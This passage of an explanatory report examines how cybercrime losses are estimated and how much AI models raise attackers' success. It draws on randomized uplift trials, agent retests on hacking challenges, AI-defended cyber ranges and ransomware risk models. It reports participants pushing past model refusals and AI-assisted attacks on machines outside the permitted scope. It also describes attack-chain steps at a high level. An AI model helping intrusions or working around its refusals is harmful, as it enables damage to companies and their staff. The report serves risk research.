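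Official statistics provide a rough check. According to the ONS, Britain's statistics office, vehicle production fell 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off the month's GDP, or roughly £400 million of output. More was lost in October. Some of the fall came from restructuring elsewhere, which cut production of commercial vehicles, rather than from JLR. These figures support a very large loss but are too rough to distinguish £1.6 billion from £2.1 billion.

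The costs that JLR booked come to about $350 million, which is below a $1 billion trigger. If lost income counts as damage to property, the attack exceeds that trigger, because JLR's own loss was more than $1.2 billion on the CMC's estimate and the British total was about $2.55 billion. It is unclear whether lost income counts under the state laws, and the answer would by itself decide whether an attack like this one was large enough.

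### NotPetya and its $10 billion

NotPetya was a self-spreading program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no real way to get their files back, and within hours it had spread to companies around the world. The usual figure for its cost, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed the assessment to the journalist Andy Greenberg for *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). The White House didn't publish a breakdown of the figure or the method behind it.

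Greenberg also lists losses at six large companies: $870 million at the drugmaker Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at the building-materials company Saint-Gobain, $300 million at the shipping line Maersk, $188 million at the food company Mondelez and $129 million at Reckitt Benckiser, which makes household goods. These losses total about $2.3 billion. The other $7.7 billion of the $10 billion total would have to come from thousands of victims, and there is no public list of them. That is possible, because the program hit a large part of Ukraine's economy, but nobody outside the government can check it.

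Even the figures for individual companies vary by source. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, about 60% more than the figure on Greenberg's list. Still, losses at six companies total $2.3 billion, so NotPetya cost more than $1 billion, at least if lost income counts. The $10 billion figure is much less certain and would be a poor basis for estimating the cost of a similar attack today.

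### Accounts and insurance claims

Auditors check company accounts, and executives can get into trouble for inventing numbers. But companies choose which costs to label as cyber-related, and many small or private companies publish no accounts.

Companies also report different measures of loss. The CMC estimated that the spring 2025 attacks on the British retailers M&S and Co-op would cost £270–440 million. The BBC notes that the companies cited a higher total, £506 million, but that total adds about £300 million of lost profit at M&S to £206 million of lost sales at Co-op. Co-op reported £80 million of lost profit in its half-year results. Using profit for both companies gives about £380 million, which is within the CMC's range.

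Insurance claims are better documented than most losses, because an insurer normally wants evidence before it pays. But claims show only insured losses, after deductibles and up to the limit of the policy. If a company loses $30 million but its policy pays at most $10 million, the payout is $10 million. Losses at companies other than the one attacked are especially likely to be missing. Wells quotes the CMC's warning that policies may not cover a supplier whose biggest customer has to stop buying. According to Insurance Business' *We don’t know where 40,000 new cars are*, policies that do cover such losses often apply only to named companies or particular causes. Many of the small firms that depended on JLR may therefore have lost money without any insurer recording it.

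The attacker's identity can affect whether an insurer pays, even though the loss is the same. Merck's insurers refused to cover its losses from NotPetya, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, nearly six years after the attack, and the remaining insurers later settled. Identifying an attacker is also often slow. A loose group of criminals first claimed responsibility for the JLR attack, but investigators have since come to suspect Russian hackers, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026).

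### Complaints to the police

The best-known figures on internet crime come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2024 it received nearly 860,000 complaints, with total losses of $16.6 billion. IC3 gives an average loss of about $19,000 across all complaints, but only about 256,000 of them involved a loss of money, and the average for those was about $65,000.

A former head of IC3 said that its complaints represented only 10–12% of American victims in 2016. Lukosiute and colleagues illustrate how this rate could be used to estimate worldwide losses. They multiply the $16.6 billion in reported losses by 10 to account for missing reports, and by 3.8 because the world economy is 3.8 times as large as America's, which gives about $630 billion. Assuming that 90% of victims report their losses, instead of 10%, lowers the estimate to $70 billion.

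The 90% is unrealistic, as Lukosiute and colleagues say, but the factor of 10 is probably also too high. It assumes that people who don't report lose as much on average as people who do. Somebody who loses $80 to a fake online shop is surely less likely to fill in an FBI form than somebody who loses a house deposit. The reports also include some money that victims later get back, but they mostly leave out the cost of cleaning up after an attack.

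The gap between reported and estimated losses is still very large in newer figures. *‘What a fool I was’* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, gives a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses, against estimates of more than $500 billion a year.

### How one false answer can add $10 billion

A survey of randomly chosen people avoids the problem of missing complaints, because the researchers go to the victims. But it has a different problem. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people how much they lost to cybercrime last year, and scale the answers up to a population of 200 million. Each person in the survey then stands for 200,000 people. If one of them wrongly claims to have lost $50,000, the national estimate rises by

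$50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion

This example comes from *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research. The person may have lied, but they might instead have included a bad investment, misremembered the year or typed an extra zero.

False answers in a survey of losses mostly don't cancel out, as they can between parties in an election poll, because nobody can report a loss of minus $50,000. A victim who forgets a $300 loss lowers the total slightly, whereas an imaginary loss can be any size. A larger survey doesn't remove this bias. With 10,000 people, one false claim of $50,000 adds only $1 billion to the estimate, but we would expect ten times as many false claims as with 1,000 people.

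Florêncio and Herley cite a 2006 survey on identity theft for the US Federal Trade Commission, in which two people's answers would have added about $37 billion to the national total. The Commission left those answers out, which was probably sensible, but including them would have more than doubled the published estimate.

Researchers can't throw out every large survey answer, because a few victims suffer most of the losses. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites the economist Sasha Romanosky's analysis of over 12,000 incidents, in which the average cost was $6 million but half the incidents cost less than $170,000 (the median). A small number of huge losses made the average 35 times the median. A survey's total will therefore be too low if the sample happens to miss those victims, and much too high if it happens to include one too many.

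### Multiplying frequency by severity

A company can't determine its risk for next year from past losses, especially if it has never had a serious attack. Many companies use FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method that the security executive Jack Jones developed and The Open Group, a standards body, publishes. It applies a version of the formula for expected yearly loss to one organization. Its two main parts are how often losses happen and how much each one costs.

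FAIR breaks both parts down further. The frequency of losses is the number of attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds. The cost consists of primary losses, such as downtime and repairs, and secondary losses, which arise when other people react, for example by suing or taking their business elsewhere.

Suppose a company expects 10 serious attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, for an average of 0.5 successful attacks a year. Each successful attack costs $2 million directly and has a 20% chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs another $5 million. The average cost of a successful attack is therefore $3 million, and the expected yearly loss is $1.5 million. In practice, analysts enter a range for each number instead of a single value, and a computer draws from the ranges thousands of times to show how much the losses vary. In the example, the company would have no successful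 attack in about 60% of years, and in a bad year it could lose $7 million or more.

The calculation is simple, but people often have to guess its inputs, and very different guesses can produce the same result. Anterola and colleagues apply the same multiplication to the whole world. For one kind of crime, phishing and account theft, they multiply 80 million attempts a year by a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success to get $80 billion. But 800 million attempts with a 1% success rate would also give $80 billion. They describe their inputs as illustrative and chose them to divide up an existing world total of $500 billion, so the fact that the parts add up to that total is not evidence that it is right.

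Some models leave out how often attacks happen. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published three in 2018, with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. As Lukosiute and colleagues explain, the first two calculate how much value attacks could destroy, without accounting for how likely the attacks are. The second treats every asset as exposed, including a cornfield, an example RAND itself gives. The third takes about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database, and in effect assumes that every company in a sector loses the same share of revenue as the victims did. Its total is about 22% of the world economy. These models may indicate how much could be lost, but they don't measure actual losses in a year.

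### How Lukosiute and colleagues reached $500 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues compared 27 estimates for their 2026 study of global cybercrime. Seven came directly from the original sources. The researchers roughly calculated the other 20 themselves from data such as surveys, police complaints, cryptocurrency payments and the earnings of scam gangs. Using the sources they trusted most, they arrived at a total of about $500 billion a year, made up of $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses to businesses and other institutions, and $100 billion in security spending.

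The figure for businesses starts with a British government survey of 2,180 companies. In the survey, 43% had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those had suffered a real consequence such as stolen money or lost files. The worst incident cost the affected companies £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three gives an average of about $726 for every company in the country, including those that lost nothing. The scaling then goes like this:

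$726 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion

The factor of 3 accounts for incidents other than the worst one, and 1.4 million is the number of British businesses with employees. The factor of 1.8 adds the public sector, and the factor of 32 scales the British total to the world by the size of the economy. Lukosiute and colleagues round the result to $200 billion.

The first multiplier, 3, is the weakest. Companies that had been attacked reported an average of around 20 attacks a year. If only the worst attack cost anything, the multiplier should be 1 and the world total would be about $59 billion. If all 20 cost the same, the multiplier should be 20 and the total would be about $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues think the true total is closer to the lower figure, because the worst attack probably accounts for a lot of the damage, but they call their choice of 3 a subjective judgment.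 The British government warns against scaling up the survey's cost figures.

The survey also got cost figures from fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees, so it could easily miss the largest losses. The calculation implies that attacks cost British businesses about £2.4 billion a year, before scaling up to include the public sector and the rest of the world. The CMC estimates that the JLR attack alone cost £1.9 billion. The two figures don't cover exactly the same costs, but the comparison suggests that one very bad incident can cost nearly as much as a survey of ordinary companies implies for a whole year.

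For individuals, the study uses a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults by Casey Breen, Cormac Herley and Elissa Redmiles. (This is the same Herley who had warned about such surveys in 2011.)

Breen and colleagues asked about six kinds of crime and found an average loss of about $49 per adult, including those who lost nothing. Lukosiute and colleagues raise this by 25% for inflation and divide it by 0.30, because the six crimes made up about 30% of cybercrime against individuals. They then multiply by 267 million American adults, and by 3.8 to scale the total to the world, which gives about $207 billion.

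About $38 of the $49 comes from bank and credit card fraud, which only about 1% of the sample (a little over 100 people) reported. A single false claim of a $50,000 loss would raise the average by $5 and the world total by about $21 billion.

The 30% is also doubtful. It is a share of incidents, and the crimes outside the survey include investment fraud, where victims tend to lose far more. The study's table lists a share of 14% for 2024, but the calculation beside it divides by 30%. Using 14% would raise the estimate of individuals' losses to about $444 billion and the overall total to nearly $750 billion.

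Three market research firms put security spending in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a rough midpoint. They assume that half of it pays for responding to attacks, which the business figure already covers, so they count only the other $100 billion. Including security spending makes a big difference in some studies. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) cites work by Ross Anderson and colleagues, who found that the indirect and security costs of typical online fraud were about ten times the direct losses.

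The three parts add up to about $500 billion, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the $750 billion is well within it. The interval appears to be a judgment about all these uncertainties together, since a sampling error can't be calculated for a guessed multiplier.

If cybercrime losses total $500 billion a year, the central estimate, AI would have to raise them by 20% to add $100 billion a year, by 2% to add $10 billion and by 0.2% to add $1 billion. These percentages would be five times as high if the true total is $100 billion, and half as high if it is $1 trillion.

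### What the $500 billion leaves out

The total excludes what Lukosiute and colleagues call indirect costs: interrupted business, stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and lost trust in online services. It still includes a small part of these costs, because the British survey counts some staff time. Interrupted business made up nearly all of the £1.9 billion cost of the JLR attack, so the study's definition would exclude most of that amount. It is therefore risky to compare the $500 billion total with the cost of a single large attack, or to use it for a rule that counts lost income.

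It also leaves out harm that is hard to put in dollars, such as the distress of fraud victims and the suffering of people whom gangs force to work in scam centers. Some intrusions are missing because nobody has found them yet. In Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state campaign, hackers stayed inside some American networks for at least five years before anyone noticed.

### Why some totals are in the trillions

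Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing firm, made the widely quoted claim that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion in 2025. The *Global Cybercrime Report 2026* (2026) from Proxyrack, which sells internet proxy services, gives $11.88 trillion for 2026. Both figures include indirect costs such as halted operations and lost confidence or reputation, so they should be higher than Lukosiute and colleagues' $500 billion. But they are more than 20 times as large, and indirect costs would explain that gap only if those costs were about 20 times everything Lukosiute and colleagues counted.

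The $10.5 trillion is also a projection. Cybersecurity Ventures made it in 2020 by starting from $6 trillion for 2021 and adding 15% a year, so it includes no data from 2025. The firm now describes the number on its site as "a call to action". Lukosiute and colleagues list a similar figure, $9.5 trillion for 2024, among the estimates with no published method, and note that security vendors can gain publicity from large totals. *Net Losses*, an older report by the think tank CSIS and the security company McAfee, gave a much lower estimate of more than $400 billion a year.

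When AI's effect is estimated as a percentage increase in losses, the dollar damage depends on which estimate of total losses is used. If AI raised losses by 1%, the added damage would be $5 billion a year using the total from Lukosiute and colleagues, and $105 billion using the total from Cybersecurity Ventures.

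## What do experiments show about how much AI helps attackers?

AI can raise losses by making attackers more successful, and researchers can measure this effect in an experiment. They give a group of people the same hacking tasks and randomly pick half of them to use an AI model. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. If 30% of the people without AI finish a task and 45% of those with AI do, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

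Assigning AI at random matters because people who choose to use it may already be better hackers or more motivated. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the group without AI shows roughly what the other group would have done without it. This is the L₀ that nobody can observe for a real attack, although the experiment provides it only for one set of people and tasks.

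*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), companies and governments increasingly cite randomized controlled trials when deciding whether to release a model, even though the results depend on who takes part, how much time they have and which tasks they attempt.

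### RAND's trial for the British government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to run a randomized trial with people who were not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

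The participants attempted three attack chains, each a sequence of steps that makes up a complete attack. The tasks involved moving around networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced them.

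AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Outside a laboratory, this help might mainly increase the number of people who try an attack. A trial can't measure that effect because the researchers recruit all the participants.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. The comparison also excludes people who did not finish, which partly undoes the random assignment. If AI helps some weaker participants finish, they probably lower the AI group's average speed, so the true gain in speed could be larger.

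Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with safeguards on, and an attacker using a model without them might have gained more.

### What a trial of 157 people can miss

The 18-point gain is for novices only. If the 157 participants were split equally between the groups with and without AI, and half of each group were novices, the gain comes from comparing about 39 novices who had AI with 39 who didn't. Suppose 40% of the novices without AI finished the easiest chain, and 58% of those with it. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would then run from about −4 to +40 points, so AI might have made no difference to novices or doubled their success rate.

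The power of a trial is the probability that it gives a significant result when the effect is real. With 39 people per group and a true uplift of 18 points, the power is only about 37%, so the trial would miss the effect nearly two times out of three. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a success rate of p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

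where 7.84 comes from requiring 80% power and the usual 5% significance level. Because the difference is squared, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people.

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 65% | Fewer than 20 |
| 40% | 58% | About 120 |
| 40% | 45% | About 1,500 |
| 5% | 6% | About 8,100 |

In the last row, the success rate rises by a fifth, as in the invented ransomware example. The same rise across all cybercrime would add about $100 billion a year if nothing else changed. But RAND would have needed more than 100 times as many people to detect a rise of that size reliably, so finding no significant uplift in a trial of this size is weak evidence that AI adds little damage.

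A biology trial also found a sizable gap that fell just short of statistical significance. In the trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 68.8% of novices with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those with only the internet (P = 0.059).

RAND's harder chains have a different problem. If nearly everyone fails in both groups, AI may have brought people much closer to success without changing the completion rate. Even if none of 78 people finish a task, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%, which could be very profitable for a criminal who can attack thousands of companies.

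### The same challenges with an AI agent

RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026, and four weeks later published a retest that suggested the results were already out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer. Using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, including the ones that had defeated nearly all the participants. All the challenges together cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

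The models had improved since the summer of 2025, and the way people used them had also changed. A participant with a chatbot had to describe the problem, understand the answer, type the commands, and work out what to report back when something failed. A novice can go wrong at any of these steps. An agent runs the command itself, reads the error message and tries something else, so the novice's lack of skill matters much less. The trial tested AI as an adviser, so its results stopped being a good guide to what people could do with AI once agents could carry out the work.

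Results for agents can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a simulated corporate break-in, and AISI found that a later version with the same name also completed a second test network, which no model had solved before. AISI concluded that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling in months rather than years, as Help Net Security reports in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

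Sperisen and colleagues' retest had no control group and no novices, so the claim that people without any expertise could now solve the challenges is an inference. It seems reasonable, but some novices would fail to install the software, give up when it stalled, or believe it when it wrongly reported success. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same system.

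The lack of randomization matters less than usual for the harder chains, because nearly all the participants failed in eight hours while the agent succeeded in under an hour, and no plausible difference between the users explains a gap that large. The retest is much less informative about how much AI helps real attackers, since a skilled criminal who could already solve these challenges might save only a few hours.

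### People working with agents

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, published November 2026) reports a trial of people working with an AI agent. The trial grouped 40 people into 20 pairs with similar experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In each pair, one person chosen at random could use Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could use no language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same network.

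All 40 participants broke into the outer, internet-facing part of the network. Of the 20 people with AI, 13 (65%) went on to find weaknesses on the internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 (15%) without it. The 95% confidence interval for that 50-point difference is about 24 to 76 points, so even this small trial shows that AI helped substantially.

Yu and colleagues also gave participants points for each weakness they demonstrated, from 1 for minor information to 8 for complete control of a machine. The average score was 65.95 with AI and 26.75 without, and the person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The share of people who broke in is probably more relevant to damage than the score, since a criminal who already controls a database gains little from finding more ways into it.

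The highest individual score was 158 without AI and 135 with it. The group without AI also found 16 weaknesses that the AI group missed, 11 of them serious. This may be partly because people using the same model tended to follow similar paths.

When Yu and colleagues ran the same agent without a person, it scored 76 but never got into the internal network. This suggests that human direction still helped in some settings. The 20 people with AI intervened 1,131 times, and almost half of those times they told the agent what to do next. The result without a person doesn't contradict RAND's retest, because it came from a single run on a different network with a different model.

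AI also made people more likely to attack machines they had no permission to touch. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI did so, compared with two of those without it. People with AI made 505 such attempts and people without it made 8, though four people accounted for most of the attempts. In a real attack, the same tendency could cause losses at companies the attacker never meant to hit.

### Do beginners or experts gain more?

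If beginners gain most from AI, it probably adds many small losses, mostly for poorly protected victims. It is more likely to add the very large losses that could reach a $1 billion trigger if experts gain most.

RAND's figures of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants suggest that novices gain more, but the 13-point gap is even less certain than either figure. If each of the four groups had about 39 people, the gap's margin of error would be around 31 points.

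Che, Poveda and colleagues studied only beginners in *Script Kiddie Uplift*. A "script kiddie" is a low-skilled attacker who relies on other people's code. The 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code from mid-2025 AI models and some with only the internet. With the AI code, they got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks.

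A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less clear. It estimated a 59% chance that a person with the code would outperform a person without it, where 50% means no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, so the result was not significant. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few. The two analyses are compatible, but neither gives a precise estimate of the uplift. Getting one step further also causes no extra damage if the attacker gets stuck at the next step.

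Che and colleagues found that weaker participants closed 47% of the gap to the top performers when they had the code. Some of this could be regression to the mean, because people who do badly at first, partly through bad luck, tend to do better on the next attempt with or without AI.

The largest comparison by number of people comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers a three-day contest in November 2025, in which 120 teams with AI agents and 958 teams without them attempted 36 challenges. Of the teams with AI, 87 (about 73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the other teams.

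Hack The Box calls this a controlled comparison but describes no random assignment. Teams that entered with a working AI agent may well have had more skill, time or ambition than the average team, so we can't tell how much of the gap AI caused. Some challenges also tested defensive skills, and the AI teams had their biggest advantage in one of these, secure coding.

The size of the advantage depends on the method of calculation. Hack The Box's headline figure is that teams with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate of teams without it. But among teams that solved at least one challenge, the rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. The two figures cover different sets of teams, and the 3.2 is an average of the ratios for each challenge, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that very few teams solved.

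Suppose AI teams solve an easy challenge 60% of the time and other teams solve it 50% of the time. For a hard challenge, the rates are 5% and 1%. The ratios are 1.2 and 5, which average 3.1. But the AI teams' average solve rate is 32.5% and the other teams' is 25.5%, so the AI teams solve only about 1.3 times as many challenges.

Hack The Box's results are mixed on whether beginners gain most from AI. Its figure of 3.2 falls to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams, and the best team without AI solved all 36 challenges, while the best with AI solved 32. These results suggest that beginners gain more, but the top AI teams were about four times as fast as the top teams without AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

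AI therefore seems to have let weaker teams solve challenges they otherwise couldn't, and let stronger teams solve the same challenges sooner. Extra speed could let an expert criminal attack more victims per month. A contest that counts solved challenges would show little of that gain, because a very good team can already solve nearly all of them without AI.

### Tests with active defenders

RAND's challenges, like most test systems, had nobody defending them. An attacker there can scan every machine and guess hundreds of passwords without consequences. At a well-run company, that could set off an alarm, and the security team could disconnect the affected machine and change the passwords. Success rates from undefended systems therefore probably overstate how often attacks would succeed at such companies, but they may be closer to the truth for a small business with nobody watching its network.

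Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and a few exist. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack test networks with and without AI agents as defenders. On a network of six machines, the attacker captured all six targets without a defender. It captured none when a single defending agent controlled every machine, or when each machine had its own agent. On a network of 30 machines, its captures fell from 20 to zero with defending agents.

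The defender's placement made a big difference. With an agent protecting only one of the 30 machines, the attacker still captured 18 to 21 targets. In a more realistic company network, defense cut the number of machines the attacker took over by 45% and slowed it by a factor of three. When a smaller model defended that network, it detected the attacker sooner but did not change the passwords, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defense.

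These tests favored the defenders in some ways. The defenders had administrator passwords and full knowledge of the network, and in the more realistic tests they started 30 minutes early. A real company knows its network better than an intruder, but it rarely gets half an hour's warning of an attack. Several of the researchers also work for cybersecurity companies.

The perfect score on the 30-machine network has a more serious flaw. The defending agents achieved it by blocking all traffic, which made every server unreachable. At a real company, that would halt business. Interrupted production caused nearly all of the loss at Jaguar Land Rover, so a defense like this could cost more than the break-in. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an earlier contest that required defenders to keep their services running. AI agents attacked and defended at the same time, and neither role had a significant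 advantage, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.

Some newer test networks have stronger protection but still no people or agents who respond to an attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened network in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the network had automated security software but no security team. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

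### From a success rate to a dollar figure

In Yu and colleagues' trial, people with AI were about 4.3 times as likely to get into the internal network. Multiplying the $500 billion of yearly cybercrime losses by 4.3 would give more than $2 trillion, but the calculation would be meaningless. Much of that $500 billion comes from fraud, which doesn't require breaking into a network, and many criminals already use AI. Even for network attacks, an experiment leaves out several quantities that risk models mostly fill in with expert estimates:

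- Who would attack. Yu and colleagues paid each participant 1,000 yuan (about $140) to attack a network with permission. Their results can't show how many of the people who could now carry out a real attack would want to, or would risk going to prison for it.
- How often they would attack. Each participant attacked one network, whereas a criminal with cheap agents could attack thousands. Suppose a gang used to make 2,000 attempts a year and 5% succeeded. With agents it makes 200,000 careless attempts and 0.5% succeed. The number of victims rises from 100 to 1,000, although a trial that measured only the success rate would conclude that AI had made the gang worse. Barrett, Murray and colleagues, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, therefore model the total number of attacks separately, and they estimate the largest increases for phishing and data breaches.
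- Whom they would attack. The same skill might get an attacker into a dentist's office or a car manufacturer. A test network has no customers or revenue, so the success rate gives no indication of which victims attackers would choose, or whether AI would lead them to try richer ones.
- How much each victim would lose. A test ends when the attacker captures a file or a password. A real attacker still has to turn that access into money, and the victim's loss depends on things like whether it has working backups and how long it has to close. Two identical break-ins could cost $20,000 and $200 million.

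## How are test results turned into an estimate of added yearly losses?

SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt to estimate the quantities that experiments leave out. Murray and colleagues there built nine risk models, each for a different kind of cyberattack. The user enters an AI model's results on two hacking tests, and the risk model returns an expected yearly loss in dollars.

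The method has six steps. The team chooses attack scenarios, breaks each one down into the four factors of the formula for expected yearly loss, and estimates those factors for a world without AI. It then picks tests that indicate how useful an AI model would be to attackers, asks experts how a model with a given test result would change each factor, and combines the answers in a simulation. In a companion paper, Murray and colleagues write that this could, for example, let someone say with 90% confidence that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if an AI model scores above a certain level. For now, they advise against using their numbers to make decisions.

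### Choosing the scenarios

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The team classifies attackers on a five-level scale from RAND. Level 1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend. Level 3 is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. Level 5 is a top-priority operation by a leading state.

These types combine in far more ways than anyone could model. With help from four cybersecurity experts, the team dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. The remaining nine are:

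- invoice fraud by amateurs, using phishing emails;
- data theft with purchased passwords;
- stealing passwords to sell to other criminals;
- flooding a company's website with traffic until it stops working;
- ransomware against small companies, and against large ones;
- sabotage of small infrastructure, and of large infrastructure;
- espionage by a top state unit.

The team left out attacks where they expected AI to have little effect, so the nine scenarios can't be used to estimate how often AI helps attackers in general. Each scenario is also deliberately narrow, so their losses don't add up to total losses from cybercrime. A company would need many more scenarios to estimate how much damage a new model would add worldwide.

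### Ransomware against small companies, without AI

Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. In this scenario, a gang of about ten people attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The gang gets in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals data and then encrypts the victim's files. The gang is an "affiliate", meaning it rents the ransomware from a larger criminal group.

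Murray and colleagues estimate the number of gangs by starting with about 700 affiliates and assuming about 200 of them are ten-person gangs. They assume 40% of these go after companies of the right size, which leaves 80. Of those, 40% both steal and scramble data, which leaves 32, and 29% of the 32 get in through a software flaw. This gives about 9 gangs, which they round to 10, with a range of 1 to 40.

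Some of these percentages are guesses, and others depend heavily on the choice of source. The 40% share of gangs that both steal and scramble data comes from the source with the most directly usable figure. Other sources found data theft in 83–96% of ransomware cases, though some of those cases may not have involved scrambled files. Using 90% would double the number of gangs to about 20.

The number of attempts is no easier to estimate. One widely quoted figure is 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That would be more than 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 affiliates the team assumes are working, so the figure probably counts every scan or email. By the team's own calculations, a gang has time for about 150 serious attempts a year, records of past successes imply 350, and a gang that needs one ransom a month to stay motivated would have to make 400. The team settled on 200, with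 a range of 75 to 500.

The figure of 150 comes from assuming that an attempt takes one person about five days of work. Claude Code solved each of RAND's hacking challenges in under an hour, so AI agents could change this limit a great deal.

An attempt succeeds only if the gang completes every step in the table. Each percentage is the chance that a step works once the gang has reached it.

| Step | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
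|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find valuable systems and data | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Stay in contact with the hacked machines | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Scramble the files | 80% | 60–90% |
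| Get the victim to pay | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the first nine values gives 6.4%. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would therefore hit about 128 companies a year, and about 38 of those would pay. The gangs in this scenario hope for an average ransom of about $100,000, which would bring in $3.8 million in total.

Ransom figures vary widely. The sources behind the risk model include an average of about $5,000 for affiliates of the criminal group LockBit in 2025, and $330,000 for companies with revenue of $10–50 million in 2024. With 38 payments, those figures give totals of about $0.2 million and $12.5 million. The team estimates victims' recovery costs separately, and these could easily exceed the ransoms. If recovery cost each of the 128 companies $500,000 (an invented figure), it would add $64 million.

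### Linking hacking tests to real attacks

Murray and colleagues looked at 24 sets of cybersecurity tests and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. They ruled out most of the others for using multiple-choice questions, which are unlike a real attack, or for relying on a language model to grade the answers. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, which the researchers rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported to companies for a reward. The researchers use its hardest version, in which the AI has to find the flaw itself.

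The risk model's only input from each test is the hardest task the AI can solve. This assumes that the AI can also solve every easier task, which is often untrue. In the best BountyBench result the team had, OpenAI's o3 model solved five of the 47 tasks. The team had ranked the tasks by difficulty, mostly with the help of language models, and these five were in places 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41.

To turn this result into a single task, the team added up the ranks of the tasks o3 solved, which gives 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th makes 120, so the team treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three harder ones. Counting the solved tasks instead would have placed o3 at the fifth-easiest task. Neither method is clearly right, because one number can't describe a model that solves some hard tasks and fails some easy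 ones.

### What nine experts had to estimate

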